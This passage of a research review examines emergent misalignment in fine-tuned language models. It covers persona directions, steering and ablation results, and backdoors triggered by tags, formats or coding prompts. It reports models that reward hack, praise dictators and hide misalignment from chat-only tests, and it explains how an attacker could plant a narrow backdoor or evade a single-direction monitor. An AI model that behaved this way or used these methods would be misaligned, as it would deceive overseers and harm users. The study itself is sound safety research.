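The health data seems to have repaired the model only partly. Latent #10 came down but did not return to its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mostly suppresses the spread of the misbehavior and does not undo the training. Dubiński and colleagues later found that benign fine-tuning can leave conditional misalignment behind, as summarized in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026).

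Answer length can also confound recovery results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and misbehavior collapsed after about 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. OpenAI used a different model and data, so this doesn't overturn its earlier result, but its recovery after 120 examples needs the same length check before one can say what the model learned from them.

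### A direction that carries over between models

In the same month as the OpenAI paper, Anna Soligo and colleagues published a way to find a misalignment direction without a sparse autoencoder. They used a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B that differs from the original model by just nine rank-1 adapters. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. Adding the resulting vector to the original model's activations made that model misaligned.

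Nadaf reports that ablating the direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Ablating the same direction from models fine-tuned on other datasets, with other adapter set-ups, removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Directions computed separately from models with different training data had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

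If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8, removing the part of one that lies along the other leaves a remainder of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. So each model could have a fair number of mechanisms for misalignment that the others lack, even if removing the common part is enough to bring most answers back below a threshold. All the models also started from the same Qwen checkpoint, so only their fine-tuning data was independent.

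Soligo and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.04 between an adapter's write vector and the misalignment direction, an angle of about 88 degrees. If fine-tuning simply added that direction, the cosine would be close to 1. Random pairs of vectors in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.014, so 0.04 is probably not pure chance, but it is very small.

The adapter's own vector and the misalignment direction are related. Removing the direction from the vector lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%. Their downstream effects also become more similar, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40, and Soligo and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for the adapter to cause misbehavior. Plausibly, the adapter writes something that later layers convert into movement along the misalignment direction. Someone comparing the weights with known directions could therefore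 miss the reuse, as with the language backdoors of Clarke and colleagues.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether the same attention heads push activations towards the misalignment direction in three fine-tunes of the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three models. Random top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average, although heads just below layer 23 are more likely to score well in any model.

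They then put the original model's head outputs back into the fine-tuned ones.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the fall in the financial and sports models was large. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another, the transplants recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The medical model wrote all the answers used to define the directions, which may make the three look more alike than they are.

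Shared structure also appears in the weights. Nadaf reports that Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks change overlapping low-dimensional subspaces of the parameters. By itself this is weaker evidence, because bad-advice datasets share other features, such as the length and layout of the answers, and any of these could change the weights in similar ways.

### Starting from the trait

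Runjin Chen and colleagues (July 2025) started with character traits and then turned to fine-tuned models. They prompted a model to display a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference in activations as a *persona vector*. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that they made three, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Computing a persona vector doesn't require a misaligned model, so these vectors are a useful cross-check on directions extracted from misaligned models.

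When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on various datasets, how far a model moved along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait it then displayed. They also found that training on math problems with invalid solutions makes a model more evil by this measure, and proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to catch such datasets in advance. Steering with the vectors could either strengthen or weaken a trait. To prevent harmful shifts, they suggested adding the evil vector during training and removing it afterwards. This fits the efficiency argument, because if the vector already supplies the push that lowers the loss on bad data, the gradient will move the weights less in that direction.

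Nadaf lists three limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. First, when the vectors are used to monitor a model across prompts, most of the correlation comes from differences between types of prompt, and it is weaker among prompts of the same type. Second, steering against a trait at one layer does not always stop a model from acquiring it. Third, the negative traits tend to rise together. If training on bad mathematics raises evil, sycophancy and hallucination at once, movement along the evil vector may reflect a more general departure from good behavior.

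### One direction or several

The evidence for a single direction comes mainly from models fine-tuned on bad advice. Li and colleagues tested it on other kinds of data, using the datasets they had rewritten as code. These included the medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. They compared the resulting misalignment directions in Qwen2.5-32B with the direction from ordinary bad medical advice.

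| Compared with bad medical advice | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences, as chat | 0.80 |
| Medical advice, rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Aesthetic preferences, rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The format of the training data evidently matters more than its subject. The direction learned from chats about recorder solos is closer to the one learned from chats about medical malpractice than is the direction learned from the same malpractice written as code. In Li and colleagues' Olmo medical model, ablating the insecure-code direction raised misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while ablating the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. Soligo and colleagues' transfer result therefore holds only among models that learned from similar-looking conversations.

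Six steering vectors from fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B show a similar split. They fall into three clusters, one for medical advice, one for financial and sports advice, and one for profanity and malice. The medical cluster is roughly orthogonal to the profanity and malice cluster. Even so, the profanity and malice vectors steered the models trained on bad advice fairly well, while the advice vectors had little effect on the models trained on profanity or malice.

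That asymmetry is another reason not to infer mechanisms from the angles between vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives a clearer example. Vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge, computed without any reference to sycophancy, reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, even though their cosine similarity with the purpose-built vector was low. So clusters of vectors do not by themselves prove separate mechanisms.

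Steering experiments give stronger evidence that there is more than one such direction. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice, many of which are active on explanations, answers and sensible recommendations. Raising them again re-aligned the misaligned models, but lowering them in the original GPT-4o mostly failed to make it misaligned. By contrast, raising the toxic and sarcastic latents misaligns the original model, and lowering them re-aligns the misaligned ones. Dupré la Tour interprets the first group as protecting against misbehavior and the second as driving it.

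The latent whose activation fell the most also reduced misalignment the most, bringing every misaligned model below 1% misalignment with less than 1% incoherence. It is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona". Vetter and colleagues found a counterpart in Llama, a feature for claims about being an assistant. Increasing it cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They also found that in Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the features that best produced misalignment did not reliably remove it.

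These results fit several heavily overlapping directions better than a single shared direction or entirely separate ones. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mixture of harmful and sarcastic features and weaken some assistant features, in proportions that depend on the data. Bad-advice datasets from similar sources give similar mixtures, which is why one averaged direction works for all of them. A monitor that tracks one persona direction could therefore miss a triggered behavior that relies on a different mixture.

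### Whether "persona" is the right word

Calling a direction a persona implies both that it is associated with bad answers and that the model is representing a speaker with a settled character, whose many traits appear together. A direction that meant only "give bad advice" or "be ironic" would also account for much of the evidence.

The first alternative explanation is that the latents may represent bad advice. Eight of the nine models that Wang and colleagues used to rank their latents had learned from wrong answers to people's questions, and 27 of the 44 test prompts ask for help, on topics such as hangovers, money, pregnancy and scuba diving without training. A feature for bad advice would be more active in those models and would raise the score on those prompts. But it would not explain why a model wishes for power over everyone's lives, or why latent #10 doesn't affect factual accuracy,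 since bad advice is usually wrong about something.

Irony is harder to rule out. The yoga parody contains the same words that a malicious instructor might use, and readers can tell the two apart only by judging the author's intent. Wrong advice in a training set is decent evidence of a sarcastic author as well as a cruel one. The OpenAI grader excluded obviously satirical answers, so the misalignment score doesn't just count jokes, but the grader would still mistake deadpan sarcasm for malice. Wang and colleagues use "sarcastic persona" to cover latents #89, #31 and #55. "Sarcastic register" would also describe these activations, and steering with #31 produces factual errors, as one would expect from a habit of saying the opposite of what is true.

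Haseeb and Tahir make the same point about directions from averaged answers. Misaligned and aligned answers also differ in content and style, so the two researchers use their direction to trace components rather than to measure misalignment directly.

The evidence for calling latent #10 a persona is stronger. It separates jailbreaks that set up a character from jailbreaks that don't, and a general feature for harmful requests would be unlikely to do that so well. After o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or characters from well-known jailbreaks such as "AntiGPT", substantially more often than after it was rewarded for correct answers. Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their models to see what text activates the features that cause misalignment. The strongest Gemma 3 feature responded mainly to villains,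 including ones from role-play and fan pages. The sarcasm features responded to mocking writing on almost any topic, which again looks more like a register than a character.

However, training on text about villains was not enough to make a model behave like one. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written documents that most activated these features, recast as answers to questions, they got little coherent misalignment. When they instead used new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% and most answers were coherent. Wang and colleagues had a related failure with naturally incorrect human answers and vulnerable human code, which hardly activated latent #10. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that text written in the assistant's own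 style would do this more effectively. They leave open whether the format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference.

The recorder solos fit none of the three readings well. Bad taste in music isn't harmful advice, needn't be ironic, and hardly suggests a villain, yet training on it shifts Qwen in nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. Perhaps the main thing the datasets share is that their responses don't sound like the usual assistant. That would be consistent with the fall in the "assistant persona" latent, though no one has measured that latent in Li and colleagues' models.

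Chen and colleagues' "evil" vector also covers less than its label suggests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the outputs used to extract such vectors by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil. Harm in defense of wounded pride and harm in the name of an ideal were rare. The vector mostly represents the evil a model produces when asked to be evil, which may not include much of what safety testers worry about.

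A model with a settled character should also behave fairly consistently across different phrasings of a question, but the evidence for this is poor. Li and colleagues appended a few random tokens to questions and found that the harmfulness of the answers varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. The correlation between these changes and movement along the misalignment direction was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. A direction fitted to the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, so the variation has some structure that the general misalignment direction misses.

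*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests one reason why a misaligned model might be so unsteady. In this account, fine-tuning shifts the assistant towards darker characters and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. These effects are hard to tell apart by talking only to the assistant, but they can be separated by asking the model to answer questionnaires as a range of other people. If only the default character has changed, the model should still play the others as before, but if its ability to keep characters distinct is damaged, its answers should depend less on whom it is playing.

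## Tests of whether the persona structure exists before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reuse a persona direction only if the model already had it. If a direction is found in a misaligned model, training may have created it. Soligo and colleagues' 2025 misalignment direction, for example, came from a model that already misbehaved. It also works when added to the original model, but that doesn't show it existed there before fine-tuning, because in the toy example about Peru, a push along the unused third entry also changed the answer. OpenAI's toxic persona latent probably existed before fine-tuning, because it came from a dictionary trained on ordinary text, but that doesn't show whether fine-tuning needs it.

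A stricter test fixes the direction first, then fine-tunes the model without it and checks whether the misbehavior still develops.

### A subspace extracted from an untouched model

Nadaf ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation). Nadaf then fed the answer back to the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious, helpful writer. The answer contains the same tokens both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the description of the writer.

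Nadaf did this with twelve questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), recorded the differences at 24 middle layers, and kept the four directions that best summarize them in each domain. Four directions span a *subspace*, the set of all their combinations. The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the four principal angles between them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide, and averages $4/5120 \approx 0.00078$ for random ones. Averaged over the six pairs of domains, the overlap was 0.513, or 657 times the random baseline. A squared cosine of about 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so the four subspaces are clearly related but far from identical.

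Nadaf also found high ratios for subspaces built from writing style (formal against casual, terse against florid and so on) and topic, which makes the ratio of 657 less impressive. Their overlaps across domains were 0.801 and 0.455, about 1,025 and 582 times the same baseline. In a space this large, almost any contrast that uses similar prompts in every domain will probably have an overlap hundreds of times the chance level.

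A more informative test is whether the persona subspace merely captures style. For each type of contrast, Nadaf merged the four domains into a core of eight directions. The persona core overlaps the style core by 0.182, so about 82% of it lies outside the style core. Its overlap with the topic core is 0.097. The overlap with style is still over a hundred times what random cores would give, so a reckless writer does seem to write somewhat differently. Another selection of styles might also overlap more.

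The persona core contains 89% of the code subspace, almost as large a share as for the other domains. However, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on bad medical advice produce nearly unrelated directions. Both results can be true if the model has a shared representation of a reckless speaker but training on code makes little use of it. The similar speaker descriptions in all four domains may also account for some of the overlap.

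### Removing the subspace and adding it

So far this shows only that the model distinguishes the two speakers. To find out whether the distinction affects behavior, Nadaf saved a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, before training any model on bad data. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, every activation $h$ at those layers then became

$$h - QQ^\top h,$$

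where the columns of $Q$ are the saved directions. This sets the activation's components along those directions to zero and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Nadaf switched the projection off again before testing the model.

After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers across 83 groups of questions were misaligned, compared with none of 2,100 answers after fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%. The persona subspace overlaps considerably with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, but the rate was still 0% when Nadaf removed only the part at right angles to that direction. The rate was also 0% with training data on extreme sports.

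The random control is fairly weak because four random directions account for less than 0.1% of a typical activation, while the persona subspace accounts for considerably more. Removing any four heavily used directions might disrupt training just as badly, but Nadaf did not test this.

A bigger problem is that the model also stopped giving bad financial advice. The share of finance questions it answered in the trained manner fell from 90.2% to 0%, although Nadaf had set a limit of five points in advance. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which uses one alignment scale for both the narrow behavior and the broad one. Still, the experiment doesn't show that the subspace carries only the spread of misbehavior beyond finance. The model may be unable to represent a bad character at all without the subspace. Or it may have learned to give bad advice in a way that works only while the subspace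 is missing, in which case the bad advice would stop when Nadaf switched the projection off.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used a similar projection and got a more selective result. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter. Removing one persona direction during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code at nearly the same rate as the random control (8.0% against 10.4%). Because they took the persona direction from models that were already misaligned, this experiment is evidence that the direction contributes to misalignment, but not that it existed before fine-tuning.

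Steering away from the direction can have the opposite effect from removing it. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona vector throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random vectors did not raise it. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the subtraction by shifting the model further towards the persona. Projection sets the component along the direction to zero regardless of its size, so the same compensation would have no effect.

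Nadaf's other intervention adds the leading direction of the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning. The dose is the length of the added vector divided by the length of a typical activation.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

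At a dose of 0.30, the model without fine-tuning misbehaved more than the fine-tuned one. Its measured misbehavior fell at 0.50 because almost nothing it wrote at that dose was coherent enough to count. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any dose up to 0.30.

Removing the subspace from a finished model is much less effective than removing it during training. In a published model trained on the same kind of financial advice, removal lowered misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about a third. Either the finished model's misalignment also depends on mechanisms outside the subspace, or removal works less well after training. Blocking a shared persona direction at run time may therefore leave much of a triggered model's harmful behavior intact.

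### Why the same projection fails on the weights

Preventing the weights from writing along the subspace did not have the same effect. Nadaf removed the persona component from every gradient update to the matrices that write into the residual stream, and the model became just as misaligned as without the restriction (26.6% against 26.7%). It learned the narrow task about equally well.

The likely explanation is that training doesn't need to write the persona direction directly. Suppose that lowering the loss requires moving the activation by 1 unit along a persona direction $p$. A layer could write $p$ itself, or it could write 2 units of an orthogonal direction $q$ if later layers already turn each unit of $q$ into half a unit of $p$. The gradient filter blocks only the first route. Projecting the activations removes $p$ however it was produced. The gradient also passes back through this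 projection, so it no longer pushes the layer to write $q$ in order to produce $p$.

This would explain why the output of the adapter that Soligo and colleagues examined in 2025 was almost orthogonal to the misalignment direction. It also fits Nadaf's finding that the persona component makes up only 0.3% of the weight change in the published misaligned models, and that subtracting it had no useful effect. Fine-tuning does write some of the persona direction directly, though. When Nadaf kept only the persona component of each gradient update, the model still reached 11.5% misalignment, but it learned the narrow task only about half as well.

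Nadaf also edited the subspace out of the writing matrices after training. Steering at the same strength as before the edit still brought the misbehavior back. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the directions the edit was meant to remove.

The removal result favors inference over accumulation as the explanation for why narrow lessons spread, because misbehavior could have developed through other directions and didn't. The evidence from dividing a fixed amount of bad text among four domains is less clear. Training on this mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 13 nats (natural-log units) more than either a matched mixture of harmless text or the sum of four separately trained adapters, as the inference account predicts. But when the rise in the log-probability of good answers is subtracted, the mixture falls 9 nats below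 the summed adapters. The four-domain model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, which was not reliably higher than the single-domain average of 15.4%.

Nadaf's results all come from a single-author study of one model, and the removal experiments used only advice data. The results are good evidence that misalignment from bad advice depends on something already in this model before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that this something is a persona.

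### How early the structure appears

Nadaf's starting model had already been through instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Training a model to be careful and helpful might itself create a sharp contrast with reckless speakers. Running the extraction on the base model would have tested this.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* studies another model, OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the extraction used descriptions of a character, Alex, who either intends harm or doesn't. Vectors for evil could be extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still made the finished chat model more evil. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, so the direction changed a lot but kept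 some of its effect. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Neither model was fine-tuned on bad data, so this work shows that a direction for evil can form early but doesn't test whether emergent misalignment uses it.

Drake and Eberstadt found that a classifier reading the base model's activations could distinguish misaligned from aligned answers with an AUC of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used Chen and colleagues' method to build a persona vector from the chat model, without any misaligned fine-tuning. Adding this vector to the chat model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned.

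But removing this ready-made vector from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, which was 27.3%, compared with 10.1% after removing the direction computed from that model's own answers. So a vector can exist before fine-tuning and be able to cause misbehavior without being the one that a particular fine-tuned model relies on. This doesn't directly contradict Nadaf, who removed several directions during training. The ready-made vector also had its best result at the last layer, where removal may come too late. Still, the result is a reason not to treat successful steering as proof of reuse.

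### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow behavior

The efficiency argument predicts that the general disposition is easier to learn. If so, a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well should be possible but harder to train. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained both narrowly and generally misaligned models to compare them. Soligo and Turner's earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes the first experiments in detail.

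The first attempt was to mix good advice on other subjects into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Reducing that share to a twelfth eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model also stopped giving nearly all of the bad medical advice it had been trained to give.

They then penalized changes outside medicine directly. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as parallel examples in other fields, such as finance. On these, they measured how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training minimized

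$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where the first term is the usual loss on bad medical advice and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A strong enough penalty produced the narrow model.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
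| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore learn narrow misbehavior, even with a single steering vector at one layer. To find out why ordinary training doesn't produce it, Soligo and Turner compared narrow and general solutions for a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

For *efficiency*, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed to be larger to do their best, and their best was still worse than that of the general solutions. For *stability*, they replaced the trained parameters $x$ with

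$$\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for instance, this keeps 80% of the original. The narrow solutions lost performance faster in all three cases. Finally, they took narrow models, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The models became broadly misaligned.

The difference in loss is partly expected, since the narrow model had to satisfy an extra condition. The greater size and fragility of the narrow solutions are more informative, as is the 2026 paper's finding that the general direction has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The efficiency argument assumes this kind of sensitivity.

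It is still odd that a generally misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrowly misaligned one. In a discussion of the update, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model needs an internal check for whether the question is medical, and that the check's mistakes increase the loss sharply. For example, if a general model always gives the training token a probability of 0.80, its loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$. A narrow model that gives the token 0.85 when the check works and 0.01 in the 5% of cases where it fails has a slightly higher average probability, but its average loss is 0.38. A commenter objected that language models have no trouble recognizing medical questions, and the researchers do not claim to have established this explanation. If it is right, a backdoor with a distinctive trigger phrase should have less of this problem, because a check for the phrase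 can be nearly perfect.

### When training finds the narrow solution unaided

Ordinary training sometimes produces the narrow behavior without broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the chat model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the figure was 0.3%, about the same as after training on secure code. The fully fine-tuned model had learned the task, and its misalignment didn't exceed 0.75% at any checkpoint, so it apparently didn't pass through a broadly misaligned phase.

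Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the loss on insecure code changes with steering along the persona direction. In the original chat model the slope was −0.52, so steering towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning the slope was about −0.004. They conclude that a small adapter uses the persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning builds a dedicated solution that makes the shortcut useless. However, the slope for secure code was already −0.37, so most of the initial advantage doesn't depend on the code being insecure.

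Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment at a rate of 22%, close to the 25% from an adapter. Training on insecure code has also misaligned GPT-4o, so neither the training method nor the dataset alone predicts the outcome. At least for harmful advice, training leads to a generally misaligned disposition by default.

An attacker who wants a narrow payload could apply the KL penalty to triggered prompts on other subjects, but the penalty has to be strong. When Soligo and Turner used a weaker one, their models at first gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and Turner scaled up the trained parameters. The models had learned the general direction too weakly for it to show in their answers, so a payload that looks narrow in behavioral tests may still use that direction.

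## Experiments that train models to misbehave only on a cue

If a backdoor reuses a general disposition, it should cause misbehavior beyond the trained task. To test for this, researchers train a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, only when a tag is present. Then they ask it about unrelated topics, such as dinner parties or gender roles, with and without the tag. If the model also praises dictators when the tag is present, the tag has activated something broader than the trained behavior, because no training example taught the model to praise dictators.

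The test needs two controls. The trained model should behave well without the cue; otherwise its misbehavior doesn't depend on the cue. A model without this training should also behave well with the cue; otherwise the cue's wording, rather than the training, may be causing the bad behavior. A meaningless tag easily passes the second control, but several experiments use cues worded as requests for bad behavior, which may fail it.

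### A tag and a hidden character

Betley and colleagues ran this test in 2025 alongside their main experiment on insecure code. They trained models to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The models became strongly misaligned when the tag was present and behaved normally otherwise. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, calling the misalignment "hidden unless you know the backdoor".

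In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with half as much insecure code. They put the tag ALPHA in front of 3,000 insecure examples and the tag BETA in front of 3,000 secure ones, then asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world. After ALPHA, it proposed abolishing national borders, banning dissent and building a cult of personality around itself. After BETA, it talked about cooperation and human rights. The tags are arbitrary and both preceded code in training, so the difference must come from whether that code was secure. This was a one-week course project, and it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

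In *Thought Crime* (2025), James Chua and colleagues studied emergent misalignment and backdoors in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Harmless training examples can also give a model a harmful disposition that appears only with a trigger. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer, plus about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between two unusual tags. Without that instruction, the trained model normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well. When Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with the instruction, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time.

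The 90 examples contain only harmless facts, such as liking Wagner, so the model can't have copied its misaligned answers from them. It must have connected the facts to a character it already knew from pretraining, and the format triggers that character. This is probably the clearest behavioral evidence that a trigger can reuse an existing disposition. But the model may represent a famous dictator separately, so it doesn't necessarily use the same direction as a model trained on bad medical advice.

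### Triggers that nobody planted

Betley and colleagues trained their original insecure-code models on data without a tag, yet GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task, so code had accidentally become a partial trigger. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether common ways of reducing emergent misalignment leave this trigger in place.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Recipes for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all other recipes were safe. They then asked the models general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in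 the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness.

The boundary is less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misbehavior on ordinary questions for any mixture, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 misbehaving on several such questions with only 10% poisonous recipes in the mixture. A fishing trip is also fairly close in topic to a fish recipe, so the experiment is only moderate evidence of a general disposition.

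The insecure-code experiment is stronger because its cue is less related to the questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary chat requests. At test time, they either asked the usual questions plainly or added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The prompt contains no instruction to misbehave, and a question about gender roles is still not a coding task when its answer is formatted as a string.

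| | Highest rate without the coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of bad data hardly changed the average triggered rate. But on a question that offers the model one wish, the rate sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. This is unlikely to be chance, since there were six training runs at each of three shares. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under the coding prompt. The same pattern appeared in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, including after training on bad security advice from the *Thought Crime* data, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

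Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's behavior everywhere and by shifting it further in contexts that resemble the bad data. In the formula $h' = h + g(x)\,v$, training raises $g$ somewhat on all prompts and more on prompts that look like code. Training on ordinary chat examples counteracts the general rise, which makes their good answers less likely, but has little effect on the extra rise for code-like prompts because the examples contain no code. In Clarke and colleagues' dilution experiments, adding clean number lists made the behavior depend more sharply on a trigger for much the same reason.

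Training on good data *afterwards* works better than these results might suggest. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned only insecure code and trained it on up to 10,000 helpful chat examples. At the end, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the plain questions and about ten times as high, 0.41%, with the coding prompt. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and most were to two of the questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none, so some misalignment remained, but far less than the coding prompt brings out in models trained on mixed data.

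Dubiński and colleagues also retested the insecure code presented as material for a security course, which had seemed harmless in Betley and colleagues' original tests. GPT-4.1 trained on this data almost never gave misaligned answers to plain questions, but gave them 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a note about preparing a class. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same note, so the educational framing does protect some models.

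### A case from production-like training

Most of these models learned from a few thousand examples written for an experiment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a more realistic setting, where models learned *reward hacking* during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. The models became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them standard safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled chats.

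Dubiński and colleagues report that after safety training, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some tests where the model acts as an agent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication of the first step, in which reward hacking in a simple open-source environment leads to broader misalignment.

Here the context dependence probably arose in the opposite way from a planted backdoor. The models had become misaligned in general, and safety training then taught them to behave well in chats. Nobody taught them to misbehave specifically in agent tasks. The result still looks like a trigger to a tester who uses only chat prompts. An inspector looking for new weights that recognize a cue might find none, because the newest part of such a model is whatever suppresses the payload when the prompt looks like a chat.

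### When the safety prompt is the cue

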